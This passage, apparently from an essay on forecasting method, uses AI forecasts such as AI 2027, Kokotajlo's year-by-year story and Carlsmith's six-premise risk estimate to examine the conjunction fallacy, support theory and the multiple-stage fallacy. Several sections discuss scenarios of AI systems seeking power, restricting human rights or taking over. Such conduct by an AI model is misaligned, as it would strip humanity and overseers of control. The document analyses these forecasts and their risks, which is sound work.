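Each step was exactly as long as one doubling, so participants only had to double their last number. In the 1975 pollution experiment, where people had to judge the growth factor themselves, smaller steps did not help. Lammers and colleagues suggest the steps may also have worked here because the virus was constantly in the news and mattered to people personally, which could have made them readier to understand how it grew. Both explanations could be right, but matching the steps to the doubling time is the simpler one. If it is correct, a trend that doubles every four months should be easiest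 to follow in four-month steps.

People who worked in steps also supported social distancing and a lockdown more strongly, and a statistical analysis linked this to their higher estimates. Menon and Zhang found no such general shift when they gave people earlier dates for losing jobs to AI. One difference is that the Covid participants had worked out the alarming number themselves. But a virus already spreading is also much easier to take seriously than a future change in the job market.

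In the other two studies, participants answered questions about days that had already passed. In the one described earlier, they underestimated the growth in US cases by 46% on average, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. In the other, some participants first read three sentences containing a warning that many people wrongly assume steady growth and the fact that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates were closer to the true curve, and they supported distancing more than people who had read nothing. It is unclear whether the warning or the doubling time helped them, since they read both.

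### A replication with students

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the five-step experiment in November 2020 with 124 politics students in Germany. They expected a smaller error this time because most of the students had recently taken compulsory maths classes at school, and German politicians and newspapers had been warning about exponential growth for months.

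The students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and about 50,000 on 25 March. They then estimated the number on 9 April without a calculator. At that rate, the number would double five more times, to 1.6 million. Students who worked in steps gave estimates 142% higher on average than those who did not, and the latter did about as badly as the Americans had.

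The replication is a less clean test than the original because only the step group was given a hint. Jäckle and Ettensperger told those students that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, while the others had to work this out from the two figures. They acknowledge that the hint could explain the result, but think it unlikely because almost everyone knew by then that the virus spread exponentially. This argument is not fully convincing, since a person can know that something grows exponentially without knowing how to calculate the growth.

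Jäckle and Ettensperger also found that some participants in the American sample gave huge numbers at the very first step. They suspect that 10% to 15% had not read the questions properly or had clicked at random. Such answers push the average up instead of cancelling out, so the 173% figure may not be accurate. Still, the students' answers don't show this pattern, and the effect on them was nearly as large.

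The effect on attitudes is less certain. Students who worked in steps were more in favour of limits on social contact, by about 0.8 points on a 10-point scale. Their support for closing restaurants, compulsory masks and teaching partly online did not differ significantly from that of other students. With four policies tested, one can easily differ by chance, and the result for contact limits narrowly misses significance after a strict correction for this.

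Neither experiment tested whether people could predict the epidemic. Growth slowed after March, and the United States had confirmed fewer than half a million cases by 9 April. A student who followed the doubling rule perfectly would have given an answer more than three times the confirmed count. Working in steps helped people apply the rule, but it gave them no reason to ask how long it would hold.

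### From repeating a rule to asking what follows

In the Covid task, every step was the same calculation, and participants could take the doubling for granted. A conditional forecast of AI requires a new judgment at each stage: if everything so far has happened, what would probably happen next? Each answer has its own probability, and the chain rule combines them. For three events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) · P(B if A) · P(C if A and B)

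Suppose that the best AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours and that the horizon doubles every four months. That makes three doublings a year, so the horizon reaches 128 hours (a little over three weeks of full-time work) after one year and 1,024 hours (about half a year) after two. A forecaster wants to know how likely it is that companies will be able to rely on AI two years from now for projects that take a person half a year.

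The forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 that the trend holds in the first year, and 0.75 that it holds in the second year if it held in the first. Companies need more than 50% success on checkable tasks, so the forecaster adds a probability of 0.6 that the systems work reliably in practice if the trend has held for both years. All of these numbers are invented. Together they give

0.8 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.36

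To choose 0.75, the forecaster has to imagine being a year in the future, when AI systems can already do three-week tasks. Money, chips and ideas have lasted another year by then, which is a good sign, but the next three doublings may be harder than the last three. A horizon of 1,024 hours would be an eightfold increase from that point, which sounds much less strange than a 64-fold increase from today.

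The 0.36 probability covers only one path. Companies might get the same work from AI even if the trend slows, for example by dividing long projects into shorter tasks. To find the total probability, the forecaster has to add the probabilities of the other paths, again with invented numbers.

| What happens to the trend | Probability | Probability that AI is reliable enough in that case | Contribution |
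|---|---|---|---|
| Holds for both years | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Holds for one year, then slows | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Slows in the first year | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.44 |

Suppose someone hears the question without any steps and answers 10%. If they agree that the trend has a 60% chance of holding for both years, they must think the systems would then have at most a one-in-six chance of working reliably. That view is defensible, and Naam's evidence that real work is messier than benchmark tasks supports it. But people can argue about a specific claim about reliability and later check it, which they can't do with a feeling that 10% sounds about right.

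### Writing the future one year at a time

Daniel Kokotajlo used this kind of reasoning in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and later worked at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote one of 2023 as if the first had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. He worked in this order because, in his view, most authors begin with an ending and arrange the story to reach it, while real events only move forwards.

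Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for the steps in his story. He presented it as the most plausible detailed path he could think of, and expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. The table compares parts of the story with what happened, based on Collier's (2026) interview with him, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

| Year in the story | What Kokotajlo described | What happened |
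|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI models earn back their training costs within about a year | Correct |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | US export controls began in late 2022 |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | Most factories were late, and the shortage got worse |
| 2025 | Developers care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering | Correct |
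| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Happened in 2022, against people who didn't know they were playing an AI |
| 2026 | AI assistants become useful, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Correct about assistants, too low for chatbots |
| 2026 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate territories | Mostly did not happen |

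Kokotajlo told Collier that he had made his correct predictions by repeatedly asking what the obvious next step would be. If a model can predict text, developers can make it a chatbot by training it to write text well. They can then train the chatbot to write notes to itself, so that it gradually works towards better answers. After that, they can have several models call on one another and check each other's work. He thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right.

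This approach worked better where one technology led naturally to the next than where the outcome depended on politics, construction or what companies would find profitable. For example, Kokotajlo expected AI assistants to play video games with their users, because developers already knew how to train AI to play games. He now says he should have made rough calculations about the business. Processing so much video would be expensive, and the feature would bring in little extra money.

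Writing the story in order also led him to questions he would not otherwise have asked. By 2026 in the story, huge numbers of people were talking to chatbots every day, so he had to consider what the chatbots would say when asked about their own feelings. He predicted that companies would first make them deny having feelings, and that this would not last because people would find it boring. He considers the prediction partly right.

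### How well did the story score?

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions that Kokotajlo made for the years up to 2024.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The original table gives the last two totals as 8 and 6, which is an addition error.) The share of correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Some decline is natural when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. The grader had the impression that the technical predictions were better than the ones about society, and that Kokotajlo had slightly underestimated AI's abilities.

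These grades are rough. One person assigned them in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and also decided which sentences counted as predictions, including "the hype is building". Graders can also disagree about the same sentence. Kokotajlo wrote that no one would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. The 2025 evaluation lists this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year. Kokotajlo was more exact about training compute, expecting the largest run of 2024 to use about 5×10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1, released that year, used about 4×10^25.

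People also still discuss this story because it turned out well. Scott Alexander, who later worked with Kokotajlo, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that "He got it all right", then listed several exceptions. A fairer test of the method would grade every such scenario from 2021, including the forgotten ones, and compare them with ordinary forecasts by the same people. Kokotajlo has challenged his critics to show a scenario of their own from 2021 that is as detailed and more accurate. That is a reasonable answer to people who judge him with hindsight, but it doesn't show that writing in steps made him accurate. He also knew the field well and used published projections of how fast developers were scaling up their models.

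### Can readers accept every step and miss the conclusion?

Kokotajlo believes this happened to many of his readers. He had meant to continue the story past 2026, and in his unfinished draft AI took over the world in 2027. In a note he added after the release of ChatGPT, he wrote that many people who expected powerful AI to be more than 20 years away had found the story about right. He thought they had not noticed that the same events in real life would be strong evidence that something far more dramatic was about to happen.

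This is his impression, and he has no survey to support it. If he is right, reasoning step by step made each year believable, but readers didn't consider what would happen after the text ended. They may also have had reasons to expect slower progress after 2026. Kokotajlo asked anyone surprised by his ending to name an ability that AI would need for a takeover and that the story's AI systems lacked even in a weak form.

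One exchange shows how reasoning in steps can help people find where they disagree. A commenter objected to Kokotajlo's idea that AI might lead to a Dyson swarm, a vast collection of solar panels around the sun, within eight years, and put the chance that it would not happen at 99.9999%. Kokotajlo asked for other disagreements, ideally about events before 2026. The commenter named none, but gave an 80% chance that tiny machines could not copy themselves fast enough. After Kokotajlo mentioned a paper on the subject, the commenter admitted to having underestimated what such machines could do. Another reader then argued that the paper's claims violated the second law of thermodynamics, and one of its authors defended it. The participants did not reach agreement, but they were now arguing about physics rather than whether the idea sounded absurd.

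Kokotajlo told Collier that writing out a possibility in detail can change his mind in either direction. Sometimes every step makes sense and he takes the idea more seriously, and sometimes he finds plot holes he can't fix. He agrees that every layer of speculation makes the whole story less likely, even though detail can make it more convincing. If a story contained 35 independent predictions, each with a 90% chance of coming true, the chance of all of them coming true would be 2.5%.

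### AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They used much the same method, but went month by month. According to their summary, they drew on trend extrapolation, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI, earlier successful forecasts and wargames, in which people act out how governments and companies might respond to events.

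The title *AI 2027* suggests more confidence in that date than the scenario's writers had. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist who writes as titotal, points out that 2027 was not the median date for any of them; they argued only that it was plausible. The story is therefore like the 0.36 in the example above, one of several paths they took seriously.

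The authors later judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, an event they placed in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would come after 48 months, in the spring of 2029. This calculation assumes that progress stays that slow, but the authors expected AI to accelerate its own development.

### The curve behind the date

The scenario's dates came from both month-by-month reasoning and estimates of how long it would take to develop a "superhuman coder", which titotal describes as an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of the two estimation methods extended METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, until it reached the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland set that horizon at ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half.

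They gave a probability of about 40% to ordinary exponential growth and about 40% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the faster version, the time needed for n doublings, in months, is

4.5 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 · (1 − 0.9^n)

The table shows what this means before any further adjustments, such as the authors' allowance for AI speeding up research.

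| Doublings | Time horizon | Months at a constant pace | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours (about six working weeks) | 45 | 29.3 |
| 15 | 8,192 hours (about four working years) | 67.5 | 35.7 |
| 20 | 262,144 hours (about 130 working years) | 90 | 39.5 |

The last column never passes 45 months, however many doublings there are. The horizon becomes infinite at that point, wherever it started. Titotal objects that the curve would still become infinite in the same month if the horizon started at 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes. A Reddit user made this change in the authors' simulation, and the most common date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. The authors can answer that they only used the curve for a limited period, which titotal accepts as a possible defence. But a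 method that gives similar dates from such different starting points must depend heavily on the assumed acceleration.

Titotal therefore looks for evidence for the 10% figure and finds little. The forecasters had originally treated it as certain. They argued that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. Titotal doubts this, because an amateur can often manage a week's programming by following tutorials, while a year-long project takes experience and gives an AI fewer examples to learn from. The forecasters also pointed out that the horizon had recently been doubling faster. That could be the start of continuous acceleration, a single change to a faster exponential trend, or a temporary jump.

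Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He agreed with some of it, removed one argument from the write-up and released a new version of the model in which the 10% figure is uncertain. Titotal thinks most of the objections also apply to the new version. The *AI 2027* team defended the model as the least bad one available, and said publishing it let others examine and improve their reasoning.

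Outside reactions to titotal's critique were mixed. *The practical value of flawed models*, whose author had already set the probability of the faster curve to nearly zero when trying out the simulation, accepts much of the critique. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes it but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

Later data don't yet settle which curve is better, because the two only separate clearly later on. Thirteen months after the scenario came out, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That is about 3.6 doublings from 15 minutes, which would take 14 months on the faster curve and 16 months on the constant one. The result is slightly ahead of both, which supports the scenario's short initial doubling time.

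This dispute also shows a limit of reading a forecast step by step. A reader could go through the story month by month, find that each event follows reasonably from the last, and never consider the curve, because it is in a supplement. Titotal suspects that the scenario spread so widely because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. Readers who want to judge the date as well as the order of events need to check the supplement too.

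### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a more formal way to reason in conditional steps. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used it to study the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Participants first estimated the risk, then named events, typically by 2030, 2050 and 2070, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their estimate considerably. For each event, they estimated the risk of extinction again, assuming that the event had happened.

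The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. One is whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's ordinary rights by 2030. The answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year or prevented at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely these events were, and how their view of the extinction risk would change if each one did or did not happen. Scenario writers usually follow only the branch in which the event happens. In a tree, forecasters also have to say what they would believe if it did not, so their numbers can be checked for consistency.

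McCaslin and colleagues used the answers to measure the value of each question, meaning how much a forecaster expects to learn from it. One simple version is the average size of the change in belief. Suppose a forecaster puts some risk at 10%. An event with a 2% chance would raise that estimate to 50% if it happened and lower it to about 9.2% if it didn't, an average change of 1.6 percentage points. Another event, with a 40% chance, would raise the estimate only to 19% if it happened but lower it to 4% if it didn't, an average change of 7.2 points. The second event is more useful to watch, even though it would raise the estimate less.

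By the institute's measure, questions from the interviews that would be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. For questions about 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few forecasters that the difference could be due to chance. Learning the answer to even the best interview question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths by 2050 and governments responding badly, would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3% for the best question from the forecasting sites.

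The trees also showed where people disagree. Superforecasters, who were mostly sceptical of the risk, learned most from questions about concrete harm. Experts also cared about such harm, but gave more weight than the superforecasters to whether developers had managed to make advanced AI do what they intended. This is only weak evidence of a difference between the two groups, because most of the experts had put the risk of extinction above 10% from the beginning and the superforecasters spent no more than a minute on each forecast.

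This measure depends on how much forecasters expect to change their minds, so a question can score highly on it without making anyone more accurate. Carlsmith's experience with his own estimates of AI risk suggests that even careful people can misjudge how much their views will change. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once the answers start to arrive in 2030, whether the forecasters change their views as much as they said they would.

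## When does a step-by-step argument mislead?

Breaking a forecast into steps tends to make people too confident that an event will happen if they follow the steps as a detailed story without putting numbers on it. If they instead estimate a probability for every step and multiply them, their forecast can easily end up too low. Many experiments support the claim about stories, while the claim about multiplication rests mostly on arithmetic and a few well-known examples.

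### Why does detail make a story more believable?

A combination of events can't be more likely than any one of them:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every future in which both A and B happen is also a future in which A happens, so the combination cannot be more likely than A alone. Psychologists call the mistake of judging it more likely the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) give the best-known example in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The feminist bank teller was the choice of 85% of them. In a similar test about patients' symptoms, practising physicians made the same mistake 91% of the time.

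Detail seems to be most persuasive when it supplies a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58% chose it. When the age belonged to a different man, only 29% made the mistake.

The same thing happens with forecasts. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students, and 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, how likely various events were to happen in 1983. Most of the congress participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. For each question, some people judged an outcome alone and others judged it together with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric mean of their answers.

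| Who | Outcome | Outcome alone | Added cause | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |

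People often defend the Linda answers by saying that respondents take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that this can't explain the forecasters' answers, because each forecaster saw only one version of the question.

But the experiment doesn't show which of the two figures was wrong. Forecasters who judged only the break in relations may not have thought of Poland. In that case, 0.14% was too low, and the scenario reminded people of a real danger.

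Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people start with an easier question, how likely a break in relations would be if the Soviet Union had invaded Poland, and that the high answer raises their estimate for both events together. A reader of a scenario such as *AI 2027* similarly judges each step as if the earlier ones had happened, so they could find every step convincing and still learn little about how likely the whole story is.

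People also make this kind of error when they know the exact odds. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, people preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to betting on a single draw with a 50% chance. They also preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. They overrated a chain of likely steps and underrated an outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios have the same effect, making a plan's success seem too likely and its failure too unlikely. They still think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is possible.

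### Does imagining an event make it seem more likely?

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even if the person learns nothing new about it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than the other students did.

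In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the event they had imagined, which made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely simply because it has become easier to picture.

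The effect may extend to people's own choices. In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported that householders who had imagined themselves using cable television were more than twice as likely to subscribe later as those who had only heard about its benefits. Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and offered a broader explanation than Carroll's. He proposed that anyone who treats a claim as true for a while, for whatever reason, starts to see the evidence from that point of view and finds it hard to go back.

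*Imagining the Future* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2023) gives a related account of how people judged the risk of Covid in 2020, when it was new. In its model, recalling one past experience makes others less likely to come to mind, and people judge the risk from the ones they recall. If the same applies to AI, two people could reach different forecasts from the same chart because one thinks of a science-fiction film and the other of a useless chatbot.

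Carlsmith points out that people often accept a forecast without picturing it. Picturing it could correct an expectation that is too low, but picturing a future in which AI progress stalls should make that future seem more likely too. So when a future starts to feel realistic, that feeling is weak evidence for it unless the person has spent as much effort imagining the alternatives.

### Support theory

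Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built these findings into a general theory in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If A and B are the only possibilities, the judged probability of A is

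s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each description. Listing the specific ways in which A could happen tends to increase s(A), either because it reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten or because it draws attention to ones they already knew. Listing the ways in which B could happen increases s(B) and so lowers the probability of A.

Suppose a reader gives 4 units of support to "AI transforms the economy by 2035" and 6 to "it does not", which makes the transformation 40% likely. A writer then describes several ways it could happen, and the reader's support for it rises to 6, so the probability becomes 50%. If the writer had instead described obstacles, such as power shortages, regulation and a fall in investment, support for "it does not" might have risen to 9, and the probability of transformation would have fallen to 4/13, or 31%. In this invented example, the writer's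 choice of which side to describe in detail could change the reader's estimate by 19 percentage points.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a 67-year-old man hospitalized with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average probability |
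|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Redelmeier and colleagues asked for the chances of four possible outcomes for a man in hospital. Exactly one of the four must happen, so the chances should add up to 100%, but the average answers added up to more. The answers were clearly too high, because all four averages also exceeded the frequencies in the medical literature. The excess came from having more than two outcomes. When the researchers asked one group of medical students for the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay and another for the chance that he would die during it, the answers added up to 99%.

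In another experiment, 59 hospital doctors judged possible causes of a young woman's abdominal pain. Some saw two diagnoses plus "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" a 50% probability. Others saw three more diagnoses, and gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69%. Listing more alternatives also cut the average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, from 31% to 16%.

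In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported a similar effect among political experts. After they had worked through detailed scenarios for the future of Canada or Japan, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The experts with the most flexible views were the most susceptible, even though they were generally better forecasters. Tetlock's explanation was that people who can easily see how different things might happen find too many of them plausible.

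### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities protects a forecaster from treating a long chain of events as nearly certain, but it can also make almost anything look unlikely. The table shows the chance that every step happens if each step has the same probability given that all the earlier ones have happened.

| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
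| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |

If a forecaster gives each of ten steps a probability of 80% when the right figure is 95%, the overall probability comes out at about 11% instead of 60%. Both 80% and 95% could be called "very likely", so the forecaster might barely notice the difference when choosing a number for one step.

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* discusses a forecast by Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2% chance. Six stages with a probability of about 52% each give a total of 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. This doesn't prove that Silver was wrong, since events with a 2% chance should happen one time in 50, and Yudkowsky admits that he didn't disagree with the forecast in advance.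 But the example illustrates three ways in which the method can go wrong.

A step-by-step argument can mislead when people forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that Silver probably imagined the later stages based on what he believed about Trump in 2015. A Trump who had already won a string of primaries would have been a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind.

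This mistake is largest when the steps share a cause. Suppose a forecast has ten steps, each with an 80% chance when considered alone, and all of them depend on whether current AI methods keep working. There is an 80% chance that the methods keep working, in which case each step has a 98% chance. If they stop working, each step has only an 8% chance. Multiplying 80% by itself ten times gives 11%, but the correct answer is

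0.8 × 0.98^10 + 0.2 × 0.08^10 ≈ 0.65

or 65%. Once the first step has happened, the methods are probably working, so the second step has a 96% chance instead of 80%.

Reluctance to use high probabilities can also lower the final estimate. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of the nomination. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* points out that this implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. Without the market price, many people would have called those numbers overconfident, especially if they had read that events people call 90% likely happen less than 90% of the time. That warning is sound for a single forecast, but someone who lowers every step because of it applies the same correction many times.

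Finally, a forecaster may forget to add other routes to the same result, such as companies dividing long AI projects into shorter tasks.

Adding routes can also make an event seem too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this opposite error, in which someone lists many ways an event could happen and slightly overestimates each. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 65%, but at 5% each it is only 40%. The routes are also unlikely to be independent. If all ten need the same chips and the same investors, the combined chance could be much closer to 10% than to 65%.

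### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) contains the most widely discussed multi-step forecast about AI. It estimates the existential risk up to 2070 from misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
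| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
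| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

None of the six premises has a probability below 40%, but multiplied together they give only about 5%. The total is also sensitive to small changes in them. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

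The number of premises is partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) organises a closely related argument differently. One of its preconditions is situational awareness, meaning that some AI systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A careless forecaster could give this an 80% chance and multiply Carlsmith's total by it, reducing the total to 4%. But Carlsmith's first premise already covers a similar condition, so this would count the same doubt twice.

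Carlsmith knew that his framing might bias the answer. In an appendix, he condensed the argument into three premises and again got about 5%. He didn't think this did much to rule out bias, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, reviewed the report and gave his own numbers for the shorter version.

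| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones | 35% | 95% |
| Misaligned systems take power from humans on a catastrophic scale | 20% | 95% |
| Total | 5% | 77% |

Several other reviewers gave totals lower than Carlsmith's, but the format does not force a low answer, since a person willing to give steps 95% can get a high one. The breakdown into steps also shows where Carlsmith and Soares disagree. Their answers differ by a factor of only 1.3 on whether the technology will exist, but by 2.7 on how hard it is to make safe and by almost 5 on what happens if it isn't. More evidence about AI timelines would therefore do little to settle their dispute.

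Carlsmith's increase to more than 10% by May 2022 doesn't require a large change in the probability of any one premise. Six premises with a combined probability of 5% have an average (geometric mean) of 61% each, and a combined probability of 10% raises that average to 68%.

### When does splitting up an estimate improve it?

Controlled studies show that splitting up an estimate can greatly improve it, but only for some problems. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people, recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon, to estimate ten quantities, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some people guessed the quantity directly. Others estimated several parts, which were then multiplied together. The table shows the typical error for six of the ten quantities, where 10x means the estimate was too high or too low by a factor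 of ten.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Error, direct guess | Error, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushels of wheat the world grows in a year | 4.2 billion | 46x | 6.9x |
| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93x | 1.9x |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8x | 11x |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34x | 1.7x |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9x | 47x |
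| US presidents up to that time | 41 | 1.2x | 1.4x |

Breaking an estimate into parts improved accuracy for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but reduced it for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the improvement for large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they got this by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still substantial.

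The immigration question shows why the method can fail. People were as unsure about each part as they were about the answer, so splitting up the question gave them more chances to go wrong. Errors in the same direction also compound. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, an earlier experiment with 151 people, likewise found that breaking a question into parts helped most when people knew little about the subject. The paper also accidentally shows how hard it is to judge large numbers. It reported that listeners had sent 66.5 billion cards to a Philadelphia radio station, when the correct figure was 66.5 million. MacGregor and Armstrong point out the mistake and say that other papers repeated the number without questioning it.

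This method should work well for training compute, since OpenAI could calculate AlexNet's total from parts that were known fairly accurately. It is much less promising for the probability of an AI catastrophe. That probability isn't a number in the millions, and its parts, such as whether safe systems will be much harder to build, may be as hard to judge as the whole.

There is also less evidence about decomposing probabilities than about decomposing quantities. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula for how random errors in the parts affect the final probability, and finds that the benefit of decomposition depends on the parts. Long AI forecasts are also prone to systematic error, since a forecaster who is too cautious will understate the probability of most steps.

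### How to check a step-by-step forecast

Forecasters can check a step-by-step estimate by estimating the final probability directly before multiplying the steps. If the direct estimate is 30% and six steps multiply to 5%, at least one of the two needs revising. Getting 30% from six steps takes an average of 82% per step, so the forecaster can ask which steps are that likely. If none are, the direct estimate should come down. Direct estimates may be too high, because Tversky and Kahneman cite several studies in which people's direct estimates of a combination were higher than the product of the probabilities they gave for its parts. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* recommends splitting up the same problem in several ways and combining the results, which also makes it easier to see how much the answer depends on the particular list of steps.

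It also helps forecasters to write down, for each step, what they would have learned by then. If doing this doesn't change the probability they gave the step, they may have forgotten to update it. They should also ask whether the result could still happen if the step failed, and if so, add that route to the forecast.

Counting cases instead of judging percentages makes it easier to see that a combination can't be more common than one of its parts. In another version of Tversky and Kahneman's heart-attack question, students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. 65% of students gave a higher figure for the combination. When students instead estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% made this mistake, and when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55, 11% did. A forecaster can similarly imagine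 100 possible futures and count how many are left after each step.

The best check on a scenario without numbers may be to write a rival one in equal detail. This applies advice from Redelmeier and colleagues, who tell doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail instead of weighing one specific diagnosis against "something else". A reader who finds a story about rapid AI progress convincing could write another in which new data centres wait two years for power, long tasks prove harder to train for and investors cut their spending in 2028. They could then give a probability to each story and to everything that neither covers. If the total is more than 100%, at least one probability is too high.

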